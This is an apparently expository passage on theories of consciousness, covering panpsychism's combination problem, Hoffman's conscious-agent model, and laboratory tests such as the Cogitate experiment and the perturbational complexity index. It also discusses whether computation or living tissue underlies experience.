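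Panprotopsychists think the basic properties of matter aren't experiences themselves but can make up experience when combined in the right way. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers adds two conditions to keep ordinary physicalism from counting as a version of the view. The properties must be different from the structure and behaviour that physics describes, and anyone who fully understood them must be able to work out, by reasoning alone, which experiences they make up.

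Sam Coleman defends a version of panprotopsychism in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*. He thinks the world consists of qualities like the ones we experience, but that they can exist without anyone experiencing them, so there could be redness that nobody sees. Other panprotopsychists say less about what their properties are like. Positing an unknown property that would explain experience if we understood it does not identify the ingredient. Such properties would also exist where nobody feels anything, so the ingredient would have to include the arrangement that turns them into feeling.

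Chalmers thinks panprotopsychism may survive Strawson's argument. The best arguments for a gap between physics and experience rely on the fact that physics describes only structure, and he knows of no equally strong argument that nonexperiential things in general can't make up experience.

### The combination problem

Panpsychists have to explain how the tiny experiences of particles such as electrons make up a person's experience. William James set out the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If twelve men each think of one word from a twelve-word sentence, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however close together they stand and however hard they think. Similarly, if we pack a hundred feelings together, each remains what it was. A hundred-and-first feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a new fact, which nobody could deduce from the other hundred.

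The problem arises with only two subjects. Suppose that A feels only red and B feels only warmth.

1. We can describe a world that contains A, B and no other subject, and the description doesn't contradict itself.
2. We can also describe a world that contains A, B and C, who feels red and warmth together.
3. A and B are exactly the same in both worlds.
4. The facts about A and B therefore don't settle whether C exists.

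Bricks seem different. If a brick 10 centimetres tall sits on another of the same height, it follows without any further fact that the stack is 20 centimetres tall. Goff used to say that we can't conceive of the bricks without the stack. He now accepts that a philosopher could coherently deny that stacks exist, as James did when he said that water is only the old atoms in a new position. Goff thinks the difference lies in how well we understand what we are conceiving. Reasoning alone doesn't tell us what plastic or clay is, so our ability to imagine bricks without a stack proves little. But he thinks that when we attend to a pain, we learn exactly what it is to have that pain, so if we can conceive of A and B without C, then A and B really could exist without C.

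Physicalists can reject that last step because they deny that attending to a pain reveals its whole nature, but panpsychists can't easily reject it. Many of them rejected physicalism because they could conceive of zombies, and Chalmers points out that we can conceive of a panpsychist zombie too. Every particle in its body has the same tiny experience as the matching particle in yours, but the zombie as a whole feels nothing.

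Chalmers separates three parts of the problem.

| What has to combine | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|
| Subjects | A and B don't seem to guarantee that C exists |
| Qualities | physics has only a handful of basic properties, but we experience colours, sounds, smells and pains |
| Structure | a patch of red looks smooth and whole, but the brain activity behind it takes place in a vast number of separate cells |

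A few basic qualities might combine to produce many others, as a screen mixes three colours of light, at 256 levels each, to show about 16.8 million colours. But no mixture of colours will produce the smell of coffee, so a panpsychist needs basic qualities of a more general kind than any we know. Chalmers thinks we may yet find them. He considers the mismatch between the structure of experience and the structure of matter one of the more powerful objections, particularly to views like Russell's. If experience is what matter is in itself, we would expect the two to have the same structure.

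Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism’s combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that all theories face puzzles of this kind, such as how experiences of colour and sound join into one scene. Everyone may be ignorant of some key facts about how experiences combine. This is a fair point about qualities and structure, but it helps less with subjects, because a physicalist has to explain how one subject's experiences fit together without having to build that subject out of smaller ones.

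### A bond between subjects

Goff answers that A and B could guarantee C by standing in a certain relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, even if their existence alone does not. Similarly, the parts of a car engine make an engine only once someone fits them together.

Goff admits that we don't understand this relation between subjects, and says we shouldn't expect to, because each of us can introspect only one subject and so never observes how two are related. We can't learn what the relation is from physics either, because physics gives only the mathematics of a relation. He suggests that the relation might still be one that physicists already know.

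If A and B are bonded, it follows that there is a further subject, but only because Goff defines bonding as whatever relation produces one. A physicalist could equally say that neurons produce experience when they stand in a relation nobody understands. Goff replies that panpsychism is the simpler picture overall and so deserves the benefit of the doubt. But Lewtas thinks that a panpsychist who leaves a gap in the explanation has lost the main reason for preferring panpsychism to physicalism.

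We also need to know which groups of subjects are bonded into a further subject. Ten subjects can form 1,013 groups of two or more. If every group is a subject, then so is the one made of the particles in your nose, someone else's teeth and the planet Venus. Limiting subjects to organisms seems more natural, but there is no exact moment when a sperm and an egg become a new organism, and Goff finds it hard to make sense of how it could be similarly vague whether anything is being felt. Integrated information theory has a sharp rule for picking out subjects, but nobody has independently confirmed the rule.

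On one version of Goff's view, a bonded system would have powers that nobody could predict from its parts, so scientists could look for such systems. On the other version, the larger subject is nothing over and above the smaller ones, and bonding might make no observable difference.

### Subjects that merge

James assumed that the hundred original feelings survive alongside the new one. Lewtas denies this and holds that when A and B combine, they stop existing as separate subjects, just as two drops of water stop being separate drops when they run together. Both worlds in the argument above contain A, so neither is a case of such a merger.

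Lewtas uses split-brain patients to support the claim that subjects of experience can merge. If such a patient has two streams of experience and a surgeon could reconnect the hemispheres, it seems quite possible that the patient would end up with one stream again.

According to Lewtas, when subjects merge, the total amount of consciousness stays the same but the number of subjects falls, just as two one-gram drops make one two-gram drop. The brain then has to select which basic experiences to use, place them in a single field, such as red on the right and yellow on the left, and blend them, perhaps making orange out of red and yellow. Lewtas speculates that each kind of basic experience responds to its own frequencies of electromagnetic radiation. A molecule of the right shape could expose its parts to the frequencies for red, and their red experiences would merge into one that belonged to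 the molecule.

Lewtas has no solution to the problem of how experiences blend. An experience of orange may be as basic as one of red, even though orange paint is a mixture. Without blending, every shade of orange would need its own basic quality and its own brain mechanism, which Lewtas considers unacceptable.

The split-brain case is also weaker support than it seems, because a physicalist who thinks that experience is a brain process would expect two processes to become one when the surgeon joins them. The case would show that the number of subjects can change, but not that particles had supplied the experience. Nobody can measure an amount of consciousness the way we can weigh a drop of water, so the conservation law is untested. The law also has the odd consequence that falling into dreamless sleep would return your consciousness to the particles it came from, since it can't disappear.

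The merger also conflicts with Russell's argument. A quark keeps its mass and charge when it becomes part of a brain, so if its experience were what mass or charge is in itself, it would have to keep that experience too. Lewtas therefore treats experience as an additional property of the quark, unrelated to its mass or charge. This allows subjects to merge, but it gives up the place in physics that Russell and Eddington had found for experience.

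### Entangled subjects

A third answer, from the physicists Gambini and Pullin, in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, is that the problem depends on an outdated idea of parts and wholes. Two particles with spin can be in the entangled state

(|up, down⟩ − |down, up⟩) / √2

The pair has a definite total spin of zero. But neither particle has a definite spin in any direction, so nobody could work out the state of the pair from the states of its parts.

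Gambini and Pullin propose that a subject is the inner side of a physical system in a certain state. When two systems become entangled, they no longer have separate states, and the pair is the only subject. They think this also explains how there can be so many different qualities of experience, since a set of n two-state particles has 2ⁿ independent states, which is 1,024 for ten particles and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

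Entanglement is more definite than Goff's bond, because physicists can create and measure it. But they measure a new physical property of the pair. Gambini and Pullin assume that a new subject comes with it, and someone could accept all the physics and still deny that the pair or its parts experience anything. A large number of states also doesn't explain why being in one of them would be like seeing red.

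Entanglement may not draw the right boundaries either. Particles usually become entangled when they interact, and a particle in a warm brain soon becomes entangled with its surroundings. Chalmers notes that on some interpretations of quantum theory, the only fully entangled system is the whole universe. Gambini and Pullin accept that their theory needs a large entangled system in the brain, connected to the nerves, and that no one has found one yet.

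Their theory also includes something like choice. A subject lasts from the event that puts a system into its state to the next event the system produces. When an electron hits a photographic plate, it "chooses" at random where the dot will appear, and they call this a proto-volitional act. Like D'Ariano and Faggin's qubit, the electron does not compare anything.

Gambini and Pullin hope that such choices could still carry meaning without breaking the laws of physics. They point out that letters occur in English with fairly fixed frequencies, and this doesn't stop anyone from writing a sentence. But English also has patterns in the order of its letters, such as a "u" after nearly every "q", while quantum theory predicts no such patterns in repeated measurements on separately prepared particles. If the choices produced patterns, physicists could detect them and the theory would need changing.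 Without any patterns, it is hard to see what difference the choices made.

### Avoiding combination

Some philosophers try to avoid having to explain how small subjects combine into a larger one. Coleman's unexperienced qualities don't belong to subjects, so he has no small subjects to combine. He still has to explain how a subject arises from things that aren't subjects, which seems much like the original problem.

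Another option is that you are a single particle in your brain. Chalmers finds this unpromising, since that particle would be just like countless others, and they would all have your experiences. Cosmopsychists say that the universe is one subject and we are parts of it. They have to explain how one mind divides into many, which Chalmers thinks is just as hard.

A panpsychist could also say that tiny experiences cause larger ones by a special law of nature. That works, but it makes the larger experiences an addition to the physical world, and the argument from reports then applies to them.

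### Hoffman's conscious agents

The cognitive psychologist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash start with subjects and treat the physical world as the way they appear to one another. They introduced their theory in *Objects of consciousness* (2014) and developed it with Robert Prentner in *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023). It defines a conscious agent as

C = (X, G, W, P, D, A)

X is the set of experiences the agent can have, G the set of actions it can take, and W the world, which consists of other agents. The other three, P, D and A, are tables of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1. P gives the chance of each experience given a state of the world, D the chance of each action given an experience, and A the chance of each state of the world given an action.

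A small agent might have two experiences, ache and ease, and two actions, rest and move. Its world might be cold or warm.

| Table | Given | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| D (deciding) | ache | rest 0.1, move 0.9 |
| D | ease | rest 0.8, move 0.2 |
| A (acting) | rest | cold 0.5, warm 0.5 |
| A | move | cold 0.2, warm 0.8 |
| P (perceiving) | cold | ache 0.9, ease 0.1 |
| P | warm | ache 0.1, ease 0.9 |

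Suppose the agent has an ache. The chance that its world will be cold next is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. The chance that it will still ache is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 0.28. If it starts at ease, the same method gives about a 0.45 chance of an ache. In the long run, the agent will ache about 39 per cent of the time.

The definition of an agent includes deciding, so every agent that has experiences also has a table, D, for turning them into actions. A creature that only aches would be an extreme case, in which the set of possible actions, G, contains only "do nothing". The mathematics allows this, but the theory has no agent that decides without having experiences. D is also less than a choice, because *Objects of consciousness* deliberately leaves open whether an agent works out which action is best, and a table of probabilities could equally describe a coin toss.

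The calculation does not depend on whether the members of X are experiences or just states. If "ache" were replaced with "battery low" and "ease" with "battery full", the tables could describe a simple machine that moves towards sunlight when it needs to charge. Its battery would be low 39 per cent of the time.

Hoffman accepts that the mathematical model "is not, and cannot create, consciousness", as quoted in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*. *Fusions of Consciousness* says that X points to a subject who is aware even when it has no particular experience. On this view, the mathematics describes experience as an equation describes mass. But a physicist can test whether something has mass by pushing it, and Hoffman and his colleagues have no similar test for whether something's states are experiences.

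The theory also allows agents to join into larger ones. If each of two agents can feel ache or ease, we can define a joint set with four members, such as ache in the first and ease in the second, and write tables for the pair. We could write the same tables for any two people sitting on a bench, and that wouldn't show that anyone felt what both of them felt. Combining descriptions of two subjects isn't the same as combining the subjects, so James's problem remains.

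### Experience that changes no prediction

An electron that feels something would have the same mass and charge as one that feels nothing, and would behave identically in every experiment. Anil Seth, quoted in Scientific American, therefore says that panpsychism explains nothing and leads to no testable hypotheses. It doesn't explain why we lose consciousness under anaesthetic, or why an experience of blue is the way it is.

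Panpsychists can answer that physicalism as a general view doesn't predict these things either. Specific theories do, and a panpsychist can adopt one, such as a rule about which systems form subjects. If the rule failed a test, that would be evidence against the rule. But if it passed, a physicalist could adopt it too, and we would still have no evidence that electrons feel.

Panpsychists usually assume that the basic parts of the world exist in space and time, but Scientific American's *Spacetime Emergence, Panpsychism and the Nature of Consciousness* notes that many physicists working on quantum gravity expect space and time to arise from something more basic. Experience seems to flow from moment to moment, so it is hard to see how basic ingredients that aren't in time could experience anything.

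A panpsychist might say that the flow of time is an illusion. The article replies that panpsychists, who want experience itself to be basic, would then have to explain away something that seems central to it. This objection depends on theories of quantum gravity, none of which has yet been confirmed by experiment. It also applies to physicalists, who would have to derive experience from timeless ingredients. Hoffman avoids the objection by placing his agents outside space and time, but he then has to explain what it means for one of their experiences to follow another.

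### Explaining without a mechanism

If experience is basic, it may be a mistake to ask for a mechanism that produces it. In *We need to explain subjective experience*, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) argue that the explanation may have to take another form. They compare it to explaining football by giving the rules, which define what makes a series of movements a game of football without describing the players' muscles.

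Another of their examples comes from mathematics. Königsberg had seven bridges, and people wondered whether anyone could cross each exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could. The bridges joined four areas of land. One had five bridges and the other three had three each. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four did. The proof explains why every attempt failed, and it doesn't refer to stone, legs or the cause of any event.

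Signorelli and colleagues use this idea to criticise integrated information theory. Its supporters say that experience is more fundamental than the physical world, but then explain experience by a physical structure. When scientists explain water as H₂O, H₂O is the more fundamental of the two. To be consistent, the theory should explain the physical by the experiential, for example by showing that our experience of space requires a grid-like network in the brain. Signorelli and colleagues also recommend theories that treat processes, not things, as basic, such as Hoffman's agents, which Prentner, one of the colleagues, also worked on. They also suggest studying how a living body, as a whole, constrains what its parts do.

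Panpsychists could use this to answer Seth's complaint, since rules and proofs do explain things. But Euler's proof applies to anything with the same layout, including a sketch of the bridges on paper. A purely structural explanation of experience would apply to anything with the right structure, just as Hoffman's tables apply to the machine with a battery. It could explain why experiences must be arranged in a certain way, but we would still need a reason to think that a particular system has experiences.

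Signorelli and colleagues suggest a way to make such explanations easier to check. Researchers would interview hundreds of people in detail about their experiences, rather than rely on the introspection of a few theorists. They would then look for features common to all the experiences before writing down the mathematics. The interviews could show that a theory is wrong about human experience, but they couldn't test whether electrons have experience.

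## Testing the candidates in the laboratory

A volunteer watches a screen on which a faint image appears for a few hundredths of a second, then presses one key for "seen" or another for "not seen". Meanwhile a scanner records her brain activity. This gives the experimenter data on her behaviour and her brain, but no direct record of her experience. As Kleiner and Hoel explain in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), researchers have to infer the experience from a report or some other behaviour. They then compare this inferred experience with the one a theory predicts from the rest of the data, such as the scan, and the theory fails if the two don't match.

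### Separating experience from the report

Pressing a key to report "seen" or "not seen" is a choice, because the volunteer weighs what she saw against her own standard for "seen" and picks one of two actions. On "seen" trials she also has something to notice, judge and remember. If researchers subtract the brain activity on "not seen" trials from the activity on "seen" trials, the remainder may therefore include much of the activity involved in judgement and report, which they could easily mistake for the basis of experience.

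No-report designs are meant to avoid this. Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed volunteers a pattern in each eye, with the two patterns drifting in different directions. People shown such patterns see one at a time, switching every few seconds. Their eyes drift along with the pattern they see, so a camera can track the switches without anyone pressing a key. Scans showed activity at the front of the brain when volunteers reported the switches, but most of it disappeared when they only watched, while activity further back remained.

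In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) conclude that relying on reports favours theories that place experience at the front of the brain. They add that a missing frontal signal doesn't refute those theories, and that without a report nobody knows for certain what the volunteer experienced. Researchers could use the eye movements only because earlier volunteers had reported what they saw while their eyes moved. Ned Block has also objected that volunteers who don't have to press a key to report a switch may still notice it and think about it.

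### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers who test their own theory can choose methods that suit it. The Cogitate consortium tried to prevent this by bringing together supporters of two rival theories, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, and researchers who backed neither. Global neuronal workspace theory is a version of Baars's theatre in which the broadcast depends on a network of distant brain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front. The two sides agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

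*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had MRI scans, 102 were recorded with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic field, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. They looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and responded only to two particular targets. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people consciously saw even the pictures irrelevant to their task.

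| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | mainly at the back; the front adds nothing | at the front too | both areas distinguished faces from objects; the front held no information about which face or object it was, and little or none about which way it pointed |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | a burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | some areas at the back stayed active, but information about orientation faded; the front had the first burst but not the second |
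| Which areas work in step? | areas at the back, throughout | the front and the back, briefly | the agreed measure supported neither |

Workspace theory did worst on the second question. When a picture disappears, the viewer's experience changes to a blank screen, so the workspace should update. But none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of bursts. Faulty equipment probably didn't cause this result, since the electrodes at the front recorded strong responses when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere detected responses when the pictures disappeared.

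The third result was the most damaging to integrated information theory because, according to the theory, connections within the network determine what a person experiences. But the failure is less decisive than it could have been, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory predicted the effect. An exploratory measure, which the two sides had not chosen as the main test, showed brief links between the front and the back of the cortex, which fits workspace theory better. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the third prediction had failed, but took the overall results to show that the back of the cortex is enough for experience.

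That conclusion is hard to draw from this experiment. Everyone saw every picture clearly, so the researchers never compared experience with its absence. Brain activity that lasts as long as a picture is shown may come from processing the picture rather than experiencing it. Ferrante and colleagues say they were trying to find where the theories were wrong, not what experience depends on in the brain.

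They also say they tested where each theory places experience in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Nobody measured φs, and a machine could have a workspace without a prefrontal cortex. A theorist could therefore accept every result, move the proposed ingredient to another part of the brain, and leave its definition unchanged. Other theories also make some of the same predictions. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, predicts information at the back of the brain, so finding it there can't distinguish that theory from integrated information theory.

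### Later collaborations

In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, the philosopher Tim Bayne mentions a 2022 review that lists 22 biological theories of consciousness. Testing every pair of them would take 231 such experiments. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that each experiment takes years and is expensive, and that by 2025 Cogitate was the only project in its funding programme to have published results. Several newer projects have published their plans.

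One of them bears directly on whether experience needs choice. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) sets out to test the claim that what we experience can change only if we actively sample the world, by moving our eyes or directing our attention. Integrated information theory and a third theory, neurorepresentationalism, don't require this. The experiment uses an illusion in which a stationary spot at the edge of vision seems to vanish while a pattern moves around it.

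1. In the active condition, the volunteer looks towards the place where the spot vanished and presses a button when it reappears.
2. In the passive condition, she keeps her eyes still while the whole image moves, replaying what her eyes received in the active condition.
3. The claim predicts that the spot will reappear sooner in the active condition. If it doesn't, that is strong evidence against the claim.

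Robinson and colleagues were still collecting data when they published this plan. Even a clear success would show only that looking helps the spot reappear. Under the theory, almost any adjustment of attention is active sampling, and Robinson and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop all of it without making the volunteer unconscious. The experiment therefore compares more choice with less and has no condition without choice.

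*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of whether idle parts matter to experience, the problem raised by Maudlin's Olympia. The blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, has no receptors. Integrated information theory predicts that differences in how neurons are connected will distort a person's experience of space even where the neurons are inactive. Finding the distortion would be impressive, but volunteers have to report it, and only active neurons can produce a report. A rival could therefore attribute the distortion to the active neurons.

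*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the two Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can directly change activity at the front of the brain. The tests should show more clearly what that region contributes, although animals can't describe what they experience.

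These experiments mostly concern vision. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined 45 experiments that addressed theories of consciousness and found that 32 used neutral images and none used pleasant or unpleasant content. They chose their sample by hand, and under looser rules they found pleasant or unpleasant content in 6 of 57 experiments. Either way, these experiments have largely not tested Solms's view that feeling is the most basic form of experience.

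A few theories make predictions about choice. Supramodular interaction theory holds that we need experience when different systems in the brain compete for control of the same muscles, such as when someone holding their breath wants to breathe. Volunteers who held two incompatible intentions to move reported stronger feelings than those whose intentions were compatible. The difference didn't appear for muscles outside voluntary control. This suggests that people feel some conflicts over action, but not that every experience involves such a conflict.

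### The perturbational complexity index

A patient who can't move can't press a key, and the brain scans that detect covert awareness still require the patient to follow an instruction. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced a measure that doesn't require the patient to move or follow instructions.

1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers repeat this many times and average the results, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.
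2. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex responded and when. It writes the result as a table, with a 1 wherever there was a clear response and a 0 everywhere else.
3. An algorithm like those that compress computer files counts how many different patterns it needs to build the table.
4. The researchers divide this count by roughly what they would get from a random table of the same size with the same share of 1s.

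In the third step, the algorithm reads the digits in order and starts a new pattern each time it reaches a sequence it can't copy from earlier in the row. The row 0101010101010101 has only three patterns: 0, then 1, then a copy of what came before. The row 0001101001000101 has six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101.

The formula for the index is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L the number of entries in the table, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p the share of 1s. For a table with 100,000 entries, a tenth of them 1s, a random arrangement would need about 2,820 patterns. A response with 1,130 patterns would score 0.40, and one with 565 would score 0.20.

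A response scores low if it stays near the coil or if the whole cortex responds in the same way at once. It scores high only if it spreads and different areas respond differently. Integrated information theory led researchers to look for this combination of unity and variety.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) set the threshold using 150 people whose state they could establish from reports. Everyone who was awake, dreaming, or under ketamine and later described experiences scored above 0.31, and everyone who had been in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics and reported nothing on waking scored below it. The researchers then tested patients with brain injuries. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, who showed some signs of awareness at the bedside, 36 (95 per cent) scored above the threshold, as did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Those nine may have been aware without being able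 to show it, but a high score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

The dreamers and the people on ketamine scored high without responding to anything, so the index tracks more than the ability to respond, though a dreamer may still make choices within the dream. The index might detect someone who feels but can't choose, but we would have to assume that a threshold based on people who could later report their experiences also applies to someone who never could.

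This success shows that the index tracks experience well in human brains, but it does not identify the ingredient. Suppose that pressing a button makes a panel of lamps flash through a long, irregular pattern stored on a chip. The pattern would be hard to compress and would score high, even though no lamp affects any other. Its complexity would come from the stored recording, whereas a complex response in a brain is a sign that areas are interacting. Barrett and colleagues point out that the patient results fit weaker versions of integrated information theory just as well as the full one.

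### The pseudoscience letter

The letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience followed news coverage of Cogitate's first results in 2023. Its signatories complained that journalists were treating the theory as a leading, well-tested account of consciousness. They said the experiments had tested claims about the brain that other theories share or that don't follow from the theory's core. Nobody had tested the core itself, including its implication that Aaronson's inactive grids are conscious. Many of the critics restated their case in Nature Neuroscience in 2025, arguing that the core claim can't be tested even in principle.

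Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute was between two ways of doing science. Their critics start from what a system does, while they start from experience itself, and they argued that their approach also leads to testable predictions. In a separate reply, Àlex Gómez-Marín and Anil Seth argued that calling the theory pseudoscience was not a useful way to settle the dispute.

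The critics are right that a successful prediction about the brain does very little to support the claim about grids, since someone could accept that experience depends on the back of the cortex and reject everything the theory says about φs. Tononi's group also changed the formula in 2026, though no experiment required the change. But the same objection applies to workspace theory, whose prediction about the front of the brain doesn't follow from the idea of a broadcast. Supporters of Tononi's theory also helped to design an experiment that it then partly failed, which supporters of a pseudoscience don't usually do. It seems fairer to call the theory's core untested than to call the theory pseudoscience.

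Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who led the tennis experiment with the vegetative patient, extend the complaint to the whole field. In a paper that Highfield (2026) reports on in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, they conclude that grand theories of consciousness haven't proved their worth.

### When the reports stay the same

Kleiner and Hoel extend the unfolding argument to give a more general reason why these theories are hard to test. Researchers would infer a toothache from the unfolded copy's complaints, whereas integrated information theory predicts that the copy feels nothing. Kleiner and Hoel argue that a mismatch like this threatens any theory that bases its predictions on a system's inner workings. If someone can change those workings enough to change the prediction without changing the reports, then a system that refutes the theory is already possible,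 and nobody has to build it. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes changes to how a system's parts act on one another from changes to the algorithm the system follows. Computational theories are vulnerable to the second kind of change.

A theorist could avoid the problem by tying predictions so closely to reports that the two can't differ. For example, a theorist might propose that a system has a toothache exactly when it reports one. No experiment could then produce a mismatch, so none could test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think workspace theory and Graziano's attention schema theory arguably tend to tie predictions to reports in this way.

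*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that the first half of this dilemma requires more than independence between reports and inner workings. A change inside the system refutes a theory only if it also changes what the theory predicts. If a surgeon replaced some neurons with chips that did the same job, a brain scan would look different, but a computational functionalist would predict the same experience. Critics therefore have to find a suitable substitution for each theory separately.

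### Computation and living tissue occur together

Even trustworthy human reports leave open whether consciousness depends on living tissue or on computation, because every system we confidently regard as conscious is made of living tissue that does a great deal of computation.

| | The candidate computation is running | It isn't running |
|---|---|---|
| Living tissue | a person who is awake and reports experience | the same person in dreamless sleep |
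| No living tissue | no agreed case | a rock |

Almost all the experiments compare the two cases in the top row. Suppose that a waking brain broadcasts information and also runs some chemical process that only living cells can carry out. If both stop in dreamless sleep, comparing waking with sleep can't show which of them experience depends on. According to Ma and Kanai, Block argued in 2026 that we can't use introspection to decide between the computation and the biology either. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) considers it equally dubious to say that AI is obviously not conscious and to say that it probably already is. Both claims go beyond the data as long as the lower left cell is empty.

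*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) separates two versions of the view that biology matters to consciousness. On the first, living tissue matters in itself, even if a machine could process information in the same way. No experiment could support this, because the reports would stay the same, as they do in Joe's case. Researchers have already used electrodes in the visual cortex to make a blind patient see simple shapes. Anyone who holds the first version must allow that such a patient might say he sees them without seeing them.

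On the second version, biology matters because it allows a kind of processing that other materials can't support. Researchers can test this if they name the feature, show that only living things can have it, and show that experience changes when the feature changes. Klatzmann and Doerig know of no proposal that meets all three conditions. For example, experiments have linked experience to the way neurons combine signals along their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way.

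To separate computation from tissue, someone would have to test the computation without the tissue in a person who could describe the result. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed replacing one hemisphere with a machine connected to the other, living hemisphere. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the view, yet we see a single scene. Engineers could build the machine to carry out only the computation that a theory names, such as Lamme's feedback, without copying every signal that the missing neurons would have sent. If the person said that half the scene was dark but could still guess correctly what was there, that would be strong evidence that the computation isn't enough for experience. The engineers could then add biological features one at a time and see whether any brought the missing half back.

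If the person reported seeing the whole scene, the result would be harder to interpret. It would show that living tissue on that side isn't needed for such a report, but a sceptic could say that the living hemisphere did all the seeing with information from the machine. If the machine copied every signal, the person would report a whole scene whether or not the machine felt anything, just as Chalmers's Joe does. The experiment could therefore give stronger evidence against a proposed computation than for one. Nobody can build such a machine yet, because today's implants stimulate living cortex and don't replace it.
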